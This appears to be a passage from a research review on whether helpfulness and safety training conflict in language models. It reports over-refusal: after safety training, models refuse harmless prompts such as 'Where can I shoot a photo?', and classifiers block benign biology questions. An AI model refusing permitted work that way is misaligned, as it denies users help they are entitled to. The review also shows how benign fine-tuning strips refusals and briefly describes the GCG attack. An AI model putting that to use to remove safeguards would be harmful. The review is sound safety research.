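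In the LLMBar row, by contrast, the mixed model's low score mostly reflects a weakness in the helpfulness data. Each item pairs a correct answer with an attractive one that doesn't follow the instruction, and the model trained only on helpfulness data already did badly on these items. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute the harmlessness-only model's better score to robustness against deceptive answers. That model may instead favor less engaging answers, which would also explain its 15.9% on AlpacaEval.

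Model size matters here too. On held-out data from the training sets, the smallest SmolLM2 model trained on both objectives was about 6 points less accurate than the average of the two models trained on one objective each. The gap was 4 points at 360 million parameters and 1 point at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 shows no such trend, but the largest version in the study has only about 0.8 billion parameters. If the labels contradicted each other, the gap would remain at any size. It nearly disappeared in SmolLM2, which suggests that the smaller models lacked the capacity to learn both objectives.

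Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the interference among the models' neurons, the individual units in each layer. They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each objective's data and set their activations to zero. In the harmlessness-only model, this cut accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only model, it cut helpfulness by 7 points and raised harmlessness by about 5.

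About half of the selected neurons were the same for both objectives, compared with 30% for random selections. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons selected for only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

The researchers then copied activations of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into the mixed one. They scored each task +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, against +0.38 for random neurons. This supports their view that the objectives compete for the same neurons, but there were only eight harmlessness tasks. On helpfulness tasks the averages barely differed, at −0.04 and +0.09. The experiment also compares models that each learned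 one objective, so a larger model might still represent both without interference.

### Which disagreements are real

Counting opposite labels overstates the conflict, because the labels can be opposite even when the two answers barely differ. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both slight and substantial conflicts. The researchers used existing reward models to score the answers in each pair on helpfulness and harmlessness, and called a pair conflicting if the two scores favored different answers.

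| Request | Answers compared | Helpfulness, first minus second | Harmlessness, first minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address / declines | +10.09 | −45.38 |
| Help with a phishing website | Declines and offers lawful help / only declines | +16.87 | −6.19 |
| A senator's home address | Declines / declines in other words | −0.25 | +2.69 |

The first row is a real trade-off, since no answer can both supply the address and protect the senator's privacy. In the last row, both answers are refusals with the same ending, and their scores differ only because of phrasing.

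The phishing example is the most useful for judging the hypothesis. Vu and colleagues class it as an informative conflict because the bare refusal gets a higher harmlessness score (18.50) than the answer that offers lawful help (12.31). But that score is the Safe RLHF cost model's output with the sign reversed, so any answer above zero counts as safe, and both answers are. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict here only if training keeps rewarding extra harmlessness once an answer is safe. If training treats harmlessness as a limit, as Safe RLHF does, the answer that offers lawful help is better.

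Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the pairs that Vu and colleagues' method selected for labeling from PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. This is not an estimate of how often ordinary requests cause conflict, because the prompts are mostly safety-related and the method tends to select conflicting pairs. Labels for objectives other than safety also conflict. In HelpSteer, whose five objectives include correctness and verbosity but not harmlessness, the share was 58–80%, though with five objectives there are more ways for at least two to disagree.

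Some developers remove pairs with conflicting labels from the training data. Vu and colleagues tested this with three models on three datasets, replacing the conflicting pairs with others to keep the number of labels the same. The average reward fell in all nine combinations. Pairs with opposite labels can therefore help a model improve, perhaps because it learns from some of them to combine a refusal with useful help. The filter removed trivial disagreements along with real ones, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

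### Changing the target answer

OpenAI has built this idea into its training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) opens with two requests for the same technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to either comply or refuse, fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. Its training had focused on the user's apparent intent, although the danger came from the details in the answer.

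Safe-completion training evaluates the answer instead. In the first, supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one reward model scores safety (s) and another scores helpfulness (h), each from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product, h × s. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal.

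The following scores are invented to show how the product differs from a weighted sum.

| Answer to a dangerous request | h | s | h × s | 0.7h + 0.3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores can still give a dangerous answer a high reward if it is helpful enough. Multiplying the scores instead gives a dangerous answer no reward and a bare refusal little, so training favors replies that are both safe and useful.

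OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy was to refuse requests that sought, or came close to seeking, advice or instructions. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a general overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. This removed part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because people decided that some previously refused answers were safe.

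To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other version on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain follows directly from the new style of refusal, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score on the scale and safety advice gets the next lowest.

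Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provide a better check. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They also found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%; the rest were ties. In OpenAI's automated grading, however, the safe-completion model broke the policy slightly more often on malicious requests about wrongdoing, although those failures tended to be less severe.

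Biology was a harder test because useful and dangerous answers can differ only in their level of detail. On 620 biology prompts, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. These results come from one developer's models and prompts, but the controlled comparison is good evidence that much of the apparent conflict came from offering the model only two options. *ALTSTEER* (2026) later applied the same idea to refusals, keeping the decision to refuse but steering the wording toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

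### Refusal and over-refusal in recent models

If a developer has reduced the conflict, a new model should comply with fewer harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Suppose a model rates how dangerous each request is and refuses everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Both kinds of error can fall together only if the ratings become more accurate or the model has a better option than refusing.

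In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful for every type of prompt. However, the two models differ in much more than their safety training, and the helpfulness score does not directly measure over-refusal.

Anthropic's recent models show a less consistent pattern. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did but also over-refuses more often, according to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's testing. A lower threshold for refusing would produce both changes. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same exploit in the same words. A model can't tell from the request alone which of them is asking, however it is trained, and a partial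 answer may not help the defender much.

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform similarly to earlier models on the broader range of prompts covered by its usage policy, with very low over-refusal. Responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm got worse in some respects, and changes to the Claude app's system prompt largely fixed this. Both error rates can therefore be low for most topics, but they did not both improve with each generation.

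Users also encounter refusals that come from outside the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, recorded nearly 100% refusals from Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block risky requests, and these also stop some benign ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms below the level at Fable 5's launch, but kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. This caution makes the system less helpful, but blocks by a separate classifier aren't evidence that safety training and instruction tuning conflict within the chat model's weights.

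## What gradients and data ablations show when both are trained together

The second claim in the hypothesis is that the gradients of the two losses oppose each other. Most instruction data do not contradict safety data, so this claim needs testing on ordinary data. Researchers have measured the gradients directly and run ablations, in which they add or remove one part of the training data and compare the resulting models.

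### Cosines on benign and harmful data

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient of a customer's task and the gradient of a safety loss. They then replaced a growing share of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers.

| Harmful share of customer data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

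By default, Yi and colleagues use LoRA to train the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model on 1,000 examples from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They compute the safety gradient from 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They don't say at which training steps they measured the cosines in the table or how they averaged them.

They also don't say which of their two safety losses the table reflects. One rewards the safe answers in the data, and the other penalizes any departure from the original model's responses to the same requests. The second loss has zero gradient before fine-tuning begins, so it can oppose the customer's gradient only after the model has drifted, as in the toy model of forgetting.

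On benign data the cosine is slightly positive (0.02), so a small step on the sentiment task would slightly lower the safety loss. Even when every customer example contradicts the safety data, the cosine reaches only −0.16, about eight times the size of the benign value. With 25% harmful data, the cosine stayed negative throughout training. In this experiment, the opposition came from disagreement over the right answer, not from sentiment classification itself.

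The result is weak evidence about broad instruction data, because each SST-2 answer is a single label and nothing in the task resembles a harmful request. General instruction datasets contain how-to guides, role play, persuasive writing and code, and some of this is close to what a model should refuse. Testing the claim on such data would require computing a separate cosine for each kind of request.

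An average near zero can also include examples that strongly oppose safety. If the cosine falls steadily between the first two columns of the table, it crosses zero when about 7% of the data is harmful and is still about 0.006 at 5%. Yet after ordinary fine-tuning with 5% harmful data, the model gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful requests.

The choice of safety loss also affects the measurement. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, trained a Llama model on the same sentiment task and found a negative cosine in "a large fraction" of steps. Their safety loss also requires the model to refuse while the neurons that best identify harmful requests are switched off, and some of the conflict may come from that extra requirement. "A large fraction" is also weak evidence of conflict unless it is well above one half.

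A cosine over all the weights can miss a relationship confined to a few of them. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared training gradients with the direction from a chat model's weights back to those of its pretrained version. The cosine was close to zero over all the weights, and they then looked only at the 1,000 weights that alignment training had changed most in each part of the network. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the cosine for examples with large gradients was 0.28 in one part of the final layer and about zero in the middle layers. A whole-model value of 0.02 therefore doesn't rule out interference in the weights that matter most for refusals.

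### Whether safety data reduces other abilities

If the two gradients were strongly opposed, adding safety data should lower scores on other tasks. In an early test, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. With no safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or about 2% to 5% of the mixture, made the model much less harmful.

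The model's other abilities hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples, accuracy went from 77.2% to 77.1% on a reading test and from 79.7% to 79.3% on a test of physical common sense. These multiple-choice tests depend heavily on what a model learned in pretraining, so they may not reveal a conflict with instruction following. However, the model's score on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, rose slightly, from 30.2% to 33.0%.

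The safety examples also caused over-refusal. With 2,000 of them, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that sound dangerous. If so, the model had learned to refuse prompts containing certain words, and the remedy is better data.

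*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) supports this explanation. When five models were trained on refusals alone, three refused more than 80% of benign prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. Adding helpful examples made the models selective again. With 70% benign data, one model, ALLaM, refused 39.9% of benign prompts at an early checkpoint and 19.5% at a later one, while still refusing more than 92% of harmful prompts. This drop in benign refusals is what one would expect if the opposition is temporary.

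The best proportions differ between models. With 95% benign data, ALLaM refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 17.7% of benign ones, but another model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts. Even the best mixtures left the models refusing 14% to 23% of benign prompts. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that a small Brazilian-Portuguese model was similarly sensitive to the proportions. Its over-refusal nearly doubled when general data fell from about 49% of the safety-training mixture to 10.6%. That comparison used only 34 prompts, and the number of refusal examples rose at the same time.

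The Tülu 3 paper compares 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models trained on its open instruction-tuning dataset with and without the safety examples. Removing those examples cut the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7, but none of the eleven other scores moved by more than two points. The average of those eleven was 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it, so the safety data did not visibly reduce performance on them. The paper calls the safety data generally "orthogonal" to the rest, but that describes test scores, and the paper did not measure the angle between gradients.

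For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran the same kind of test by adding up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time to a base of 100,000 general examples. In the mixture for their reasoning model, adding safety data raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval, which rose from 19.0 to 33.0, probably because the starting mixture consisted of reasoning examples and had little ordinary chat.

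Adding safety data to the chat model's mixture lowered the average score from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of the nine mixtures tested. Nearly all of the loss came from the drop in coding reported earlier and from a test of precise instruction following, which fell from 61.7 to 56.0. But the instruction-following score fell whenever the added data was not designed to improve it, and mathematics data lowered it more than safety data did, to 54.0. This looks more like dilution by other data than a conflict specific to safety. Safety examples also made up as much as half of the test mixture, compared with one in twenty in the final one.

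### Whether other data reduces safety

Most of these ablations test only whether safety data hurts other abilities. The Olmo 3 comparisons have no safety score, so they cannot show whether mathematics or coding data made the model less safe. The Tülu 3 ablation provides some evidence. Removing WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the safety score from 93.1 to 95.2. The score also rose to 93.5 without mathematics data and to 93.9 without data written around invented personas. All three increases are small.

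Safety training and training on other tasks can interfere with each other by very different amounts, even though gradient conflict is symmetric. Suppose the dot product between the safety gradient and another task's gradient is −d. A small step on either loss, with learning rate η, then raises the other loss by ηd. If training takes 95 steps on other tasks and 5 on safety, and the gradients stay roughly constant, the safety steps raise the other tasks' loss by 5ηd, while the other steps raise the safety loss by 95ηd. The 5 safety steps have to offset that increase, so a conflict too weak to affect coding scores could still matter for safety.

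Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested this second direction by looking for the examples in Tülu 3 that weaken safety. Their method scores each example by its gradient:

1. Take 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. For each one, compute the gradient that training on it would produce in a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, using only the last four blocks of layers.
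2. Compress each layer's gradient into a grid of 32 by 32 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. Approximate the grid by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, so that each layer needs only 64.
3. Do the same for all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3, which took about an hour on eight H100 processors.
4. Group the unsafe answers into clusters with similar gradients, and score each training example by its average similarity to the answers in the closest cluster.
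5. Remove the 20% of examples with the highest scores, about 188,000, and train on the rest.

A high score means that training on the example would change the small model much as training on unsafe answers would. Reddy and colleagues call the filtered dataset SafeTulu. They compared it with the full dataset, a version with a random 20% of examples removed, and a version without the 20% that a larger language model judged least safe based on their text.

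The table gives the trained models' harmful-response rate under an attack called GCG, averaged over three training runs. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request.

| Model | Full dataset | Random removal | Removal by judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
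| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is the relative drop from 47.7% to 37.0% in Qwen. For the largest model, removing data at random produced 2.0 of the 4.7 points of improvement. SafeTulu also gave the lowest rates under a second attack, which approaches a harmful goal through several innocent-looking questions, but these were only 3 to 7 points lower than with the full dataset.

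Over-refusal changed by less than 4 percentage points in every model and fell in three of the four, so the models did not become safer by refusing more. Scores for general ability, mathematics, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

Removing more data did not always help. When Reddy and colleagues removed the top 5% of examples, the smaller Llama model's harmful-response rate fell from 38.0% to 35.0%. It fell to 30.3% when they removed 20%, but rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%. The examples that weaken safety therefore seem to be a minority, and a large cut also removes data that supports safety. This is compatible with the small positive average cosine in Yi and colleagues' experiment, because a minority of examples can weaken safety even if the average gradient does not.

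### What the removed examples have in common

The filter removed similar-looking kinds of data at very different rates. It removed 19.4% of a set of grade-school word problems but only 7.9% of NuminaMath, a set of harder problems partly solved with code. The language-model judge, which used only the text, removed 15–16% of each. In another mathematics set, the filter tended to remove solutions that track quantities through a story and keep those that set up equations.

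Within NuminaMath, the filter removed examples containing a Python error message at about 1.7 times the overall NuminaMath rate. Reddy and colleagues suggest that failed attempts to run code may be a neglected cause of safety erosion. But the filter removed only about 13% of the NuminaMath examples with error messages, compared with 20% of the full dataset. They also suggest that short, direct tasks may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, though they stress that the patterns are only suggestive. Nobody has yet removed one of these categories alone and retrained the model to see whether safety improves.

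The filter also removed 39% and 41% of the examples in Tülu 3's two largest safety datasets. Many of these examples are refusals, which is hard to explain if a high score means that an example works against safety training. The scores depend only on similarity to unsafe answers, so a refusal may score high partly because it covers the same subject as an unsafe answer. The filter may also have improved the remaining refusals. For example, it removed a bare refusal but kept a response that declined to help with a dogfight and offered to discuss lawful activities with dogs. The loss of safety data cannot by itself explain the filter's advantage over the judge, because the judge removed similar shares of the same two datasets (33% and 44%).

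Reddy and colleagues also tried an earlier method that is closer to measuring gradient conflict, and it did worse. It scores each example by subtracting its similarity to safe answers from its similarity to unsafe ones. Training without the highest-scoring 20% gave harmful-response rates of 46.3% for Qwen, 35.3% for the smaller Llama, 49.0% for Olmo and 9.3% for the larger Llama. The first three are close to the rates for the full dataset, and the last is close to the rate for random removal. SafeTulu is thus good evidence that some ordinary-looking examples weaken safety, but weaker evidence that they do so because their gradients oppose the safety gradient.

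Gradient comparisons also depend on when they are made, because training can create a relationship that was absent beforehand. In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used a Mistral model that had begun giving such answers after training on insecure code. In that model, a randomly chosen piece of insecure code had a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen piece of secure code 86.5% of the time. In the original model, this happened 43.1% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

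An example can weaken safety through its gradient's size as well as its direction. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 benign instructions, choosing them only by gradient size. The table gives the harmful-response rates.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Medium gradients | Random choice | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
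| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, unlike a chat model's usual longer replies. They may have damaged safety just by changing the model a lot. The result shows that a filter can protect safety without using any information about what is safe, but it does not measure conflict in joint training, because this was later fine-tuning with no safety data. Gradient direction also matters somewhat. In the test by Guo and colleagues, the 100 benign examples least opposed to safety did less damage than 100 random ones.

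## How much refusal behaviour benign fine-tuning removes, and whether conflict is the cause

A developer who trains on safety and instruction data together can adjust the mixture, but a customer who fine-tunes the finished model usually adds no safety data. The fourth claim in the hypothesis is that this later training removes refusals because its gradients oppose those of safety training. There is strong evidence that benign data can remove refusals, but it is harder to show that opposing gradients are the cause, because later training also damages abilities that don't seem to conflict with the customer's task.

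### The first results with benign data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusal behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images. Each run made one pass through the data, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

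The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5.

| Model and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

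These rates leave out partly harmful answers, which got lower scores. Both models lost more safety on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, whichever dataset the researchers used.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and an inherent tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not test one against the other. One clue in their results is that a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, even with the same data.

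Fine-tuning on narrow tasks can also weaken safety. Alssum and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Mistral models gave harmful answers more often after training on school arithmetic, film-review sentiment or code.

### Erosion after 100 examples

Guo and colleagues measured the loss in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested each chat model as released and after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned all six versions on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. They measured safety with HEx-PHI, the set of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote, and used GPT-4o mini as the judge.

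The table gives the harmful-response rates for full fine-tuning on Alpaca, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Extra safety training | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 256 examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
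| Qwen 2.5 | 10,000 examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

Each 100-example run made five passes through the data in batches of 20, so 25 weight updates were enough to remove most refusals. Fine-tuning on Dolly had much the same effect, with rates of 64.5% to 79.6% after 100 examples. For a version of Llama trained to refuse with DPO instead of supervised training, the rate rose from 0% to 67.0%.

A rate of 0% before fine-tuning did not reliably predict how well refusals would last. The two Llama versions with extra safety training both started at 0%, but were 26 points apart after fine-tuning on 100 examples. The version trained on 256 extra safety examples did worse than the model with no extra safety training.

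The size of the loss also depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, extra training on 10,000 examples cut the harmful-response rate from 55.2% to 9.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised it to 53.0%. Benign fine-tuning thus undid almost all of the improvement from the extra training, whereas on HEx-PHI it also removed most of the safety that the released model already had.

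### Whether safety is especially fragile

Guo and colleagues argue that safety is much more fragile than other abilities. If they are right, something specific to refusals must explain the difference. Ordinary forgetting may be enough to explain the loss of refusals if fine-tuning damages other abilities just as much.

General ability also fell in their own experiments. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Before fine-tuning, the released Llama model scored 68.6% and Qwen scored 74.3%. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on these two models.

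| Model and method | Harmful responses, 100 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | Harmful responses, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, full | 75.4% | 55.0% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, full | 63.6% | 69.7% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, LoRA | 4.5% | 74.2% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning removed 31% of Llama's margin over guessing after 100 examples and 93% after 5,000, so it damaged more than the model's refusal behaviour.

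For full fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues always used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 2.5 times the rate that Qi and colleagues took from the official Llama 2 guidelines, and batches of 20 instead of 128. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches make safety worse. The experiments by Guo and colleagues therefore show that 100 benign examples can remove most refusals, but they don't show that this usually happens.

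Some of the results support the idea that refusal is more fragile than other abilities. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen lost only 9% of its margin over guessing, while its harmful-response rate rose by 56 points. The clearest case is LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, which lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 3.3 points but raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 6.2% to 44.8%. Guo and colleagues also trained the models on SciQ, a set of science questions, before fine-tuning them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. SciQ accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen, much less than the change in refusals.

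Percentages from refusal tests and multiple-choice tests are not strictly comparable. A small shift in the probabilities a model assigns to complying and refusing can reverse its whole response, while a similar shift among four answer options may leave the correct one the most likely.

The very low LoRA rates after 100 examples may reflect how little the models changed. At a batch size of 32, those runs had about 20 updates, and Guo and colleagues don't report how well the models learned the Alpaca task. LoRA doesn't reliably protect refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in Llama 3.1 and a small Gemma model after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

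### Fine-tuning on low-conflict examples

Guo and colleagues tested whether conflict causes the loss of refusal behaviour by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that each of two methods from earlier work rated lowest for conflict. The table gives the harmful-response rates.

| Extra safety training | Random 100 | Lowest conflict, first ranking | Lowest conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
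| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Under the first ranking, the lowest-conflict examples did less damage than random examples in all three models, but they still caused about two thirds of the increase that random examples caused in the first two models and 86% of it in the third. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is but is not necessary for it.

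The second ranking reduced the damage in two models, but in the third the supposedly safer examples did 7 points more damage than random ones. Some of these differences may be noise. In Guo and colleagues' main results, another set of runs on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples gave rates that differ from the random column here by up to 4 points. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found surprisingly large variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. The drops of 24 and 29 points under the first ranking are probably too large to be noise alone, but the third row is less certain.

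A more basic limitation of the test is that the first ranking measured similarity to harmful data rather than opposition to safety. It compared each example's gradient with the gradient from harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and treated low similarity as low conflict. But an example can be unlike harmful data and still oppose safety.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient from harmful data is (1, 0), and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is −0.6, so they conflict. A benign example with the gradient (0, −1) has a cosine of 0 with the harmful gradient, so it would rank as fairly harmless. But its cosine with the safety gradient is −0.8, so a small training step on that example alone would raise the safety loss.

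When Yi and colleagues trained only on harmful answers, the cosine with the safety gradient was just −0.16, so most of the harmful gradient did not oppose safety. The 100 lowest-ranked examples may therefore have included many that opposed the safety gradient. A ranking made before training also can't detect opposition that develops later, as the model changes during training.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) offers some support for using harmful data as the reference. It reports that during benign fine-tuning, models lose safety as their weights move further toward "danger" directions, while the safety directions remain unchanged. If that holds generally, resemblance to harmful data is the better predictor of damage. It would also be evidence against the conflict hypothesis, because the model would be losing its refusals without moving directly against safety.

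### Optimizer settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the loss of refusal behaviour often comes from poor training settings rather than an inherent trade-off. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Dolly and Alpaca, varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update. To check that gentler settings didn't make the model learn less, they trained some versions for longer and scored their answers to ordinary requests on a scale of 1 to 10.

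They also tried weight averaging, which keeps a second copy of the weights. After each training step, the copy becomes η times its previous value plus (1 − η) times the current weights, where η is between 0 and 1.

| Training | Dolly, harmful responses | Dolly, answer quality | Alpaca, harmful responses | Alpaca, answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
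| Best settings found | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

On Dolly, the best settings cut harmful responses by more than two thirds and improved answer quality. This result is hard to reconcile with a strict conflict, in which any model that did that well on the customer's task would have to be unsafe. On Alpaca, harmful responses fell by less, and answer quality dropped slightly.

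Better settings reduced harmful responses in other models but did not eliminate them. On Dolly, the harmful-response rate fell from 63.5% to 13.3% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% in a Phi-3 model. The gains were smaller on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests. Llama's rate there fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%, and its score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 80.5 to 74.8, so some of the added safety may be over-refusal.

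The figures in the table come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "illegal". An answer that warns that something is illegal and then explains how to do it would therefore count as safe. A GPT-4o judge, which rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, ranked the three Dolly methods in the same order, with average scores of 1.59, 1.34 and 1.02.

Kim and colleagues' formula does not support their belief that weight averaging works by keeping the model close to its original weights. At their best setting, η = 0.25, the original weights make up 0.25ᵗ of the averaged copy after t steps, or less than a millionth after ten. At η = 0.01, the copy is almost identical to the current weights, but the harmful-response rate was 10.2%, compared with 16.0% without averaging. Either the results vary a lot from run to run, or the runs differed in some other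 way. Weight averaging may well help, but these results do not establish why.

Similar evidence exists for forgetting in general. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. Their main experiments tested nine earlier abilities, including refusing harmful prompts and resisting jailbreaks, and higher learning rates again caused more forgetting on average.

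Kim and colleagues recommend larger batches and Joshi and colleagues smaller ones, but both can be right because the effect of batch size depends on the learning rate. Large batches make updates steadier and fewer when the learning rate is high, while small batches give the model enough updates to learn the task when it is low.

A lower learning rate may only delay the loss of safety. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a higher rate moved a model slightly further from its starting behavior and made it slightly less safe, but the lower rate would have moved it just as far with more steps. Training settings help explain how far a model moves before training stops, but not why moving that far removes its refusals.

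### Similarity between safety data and task data

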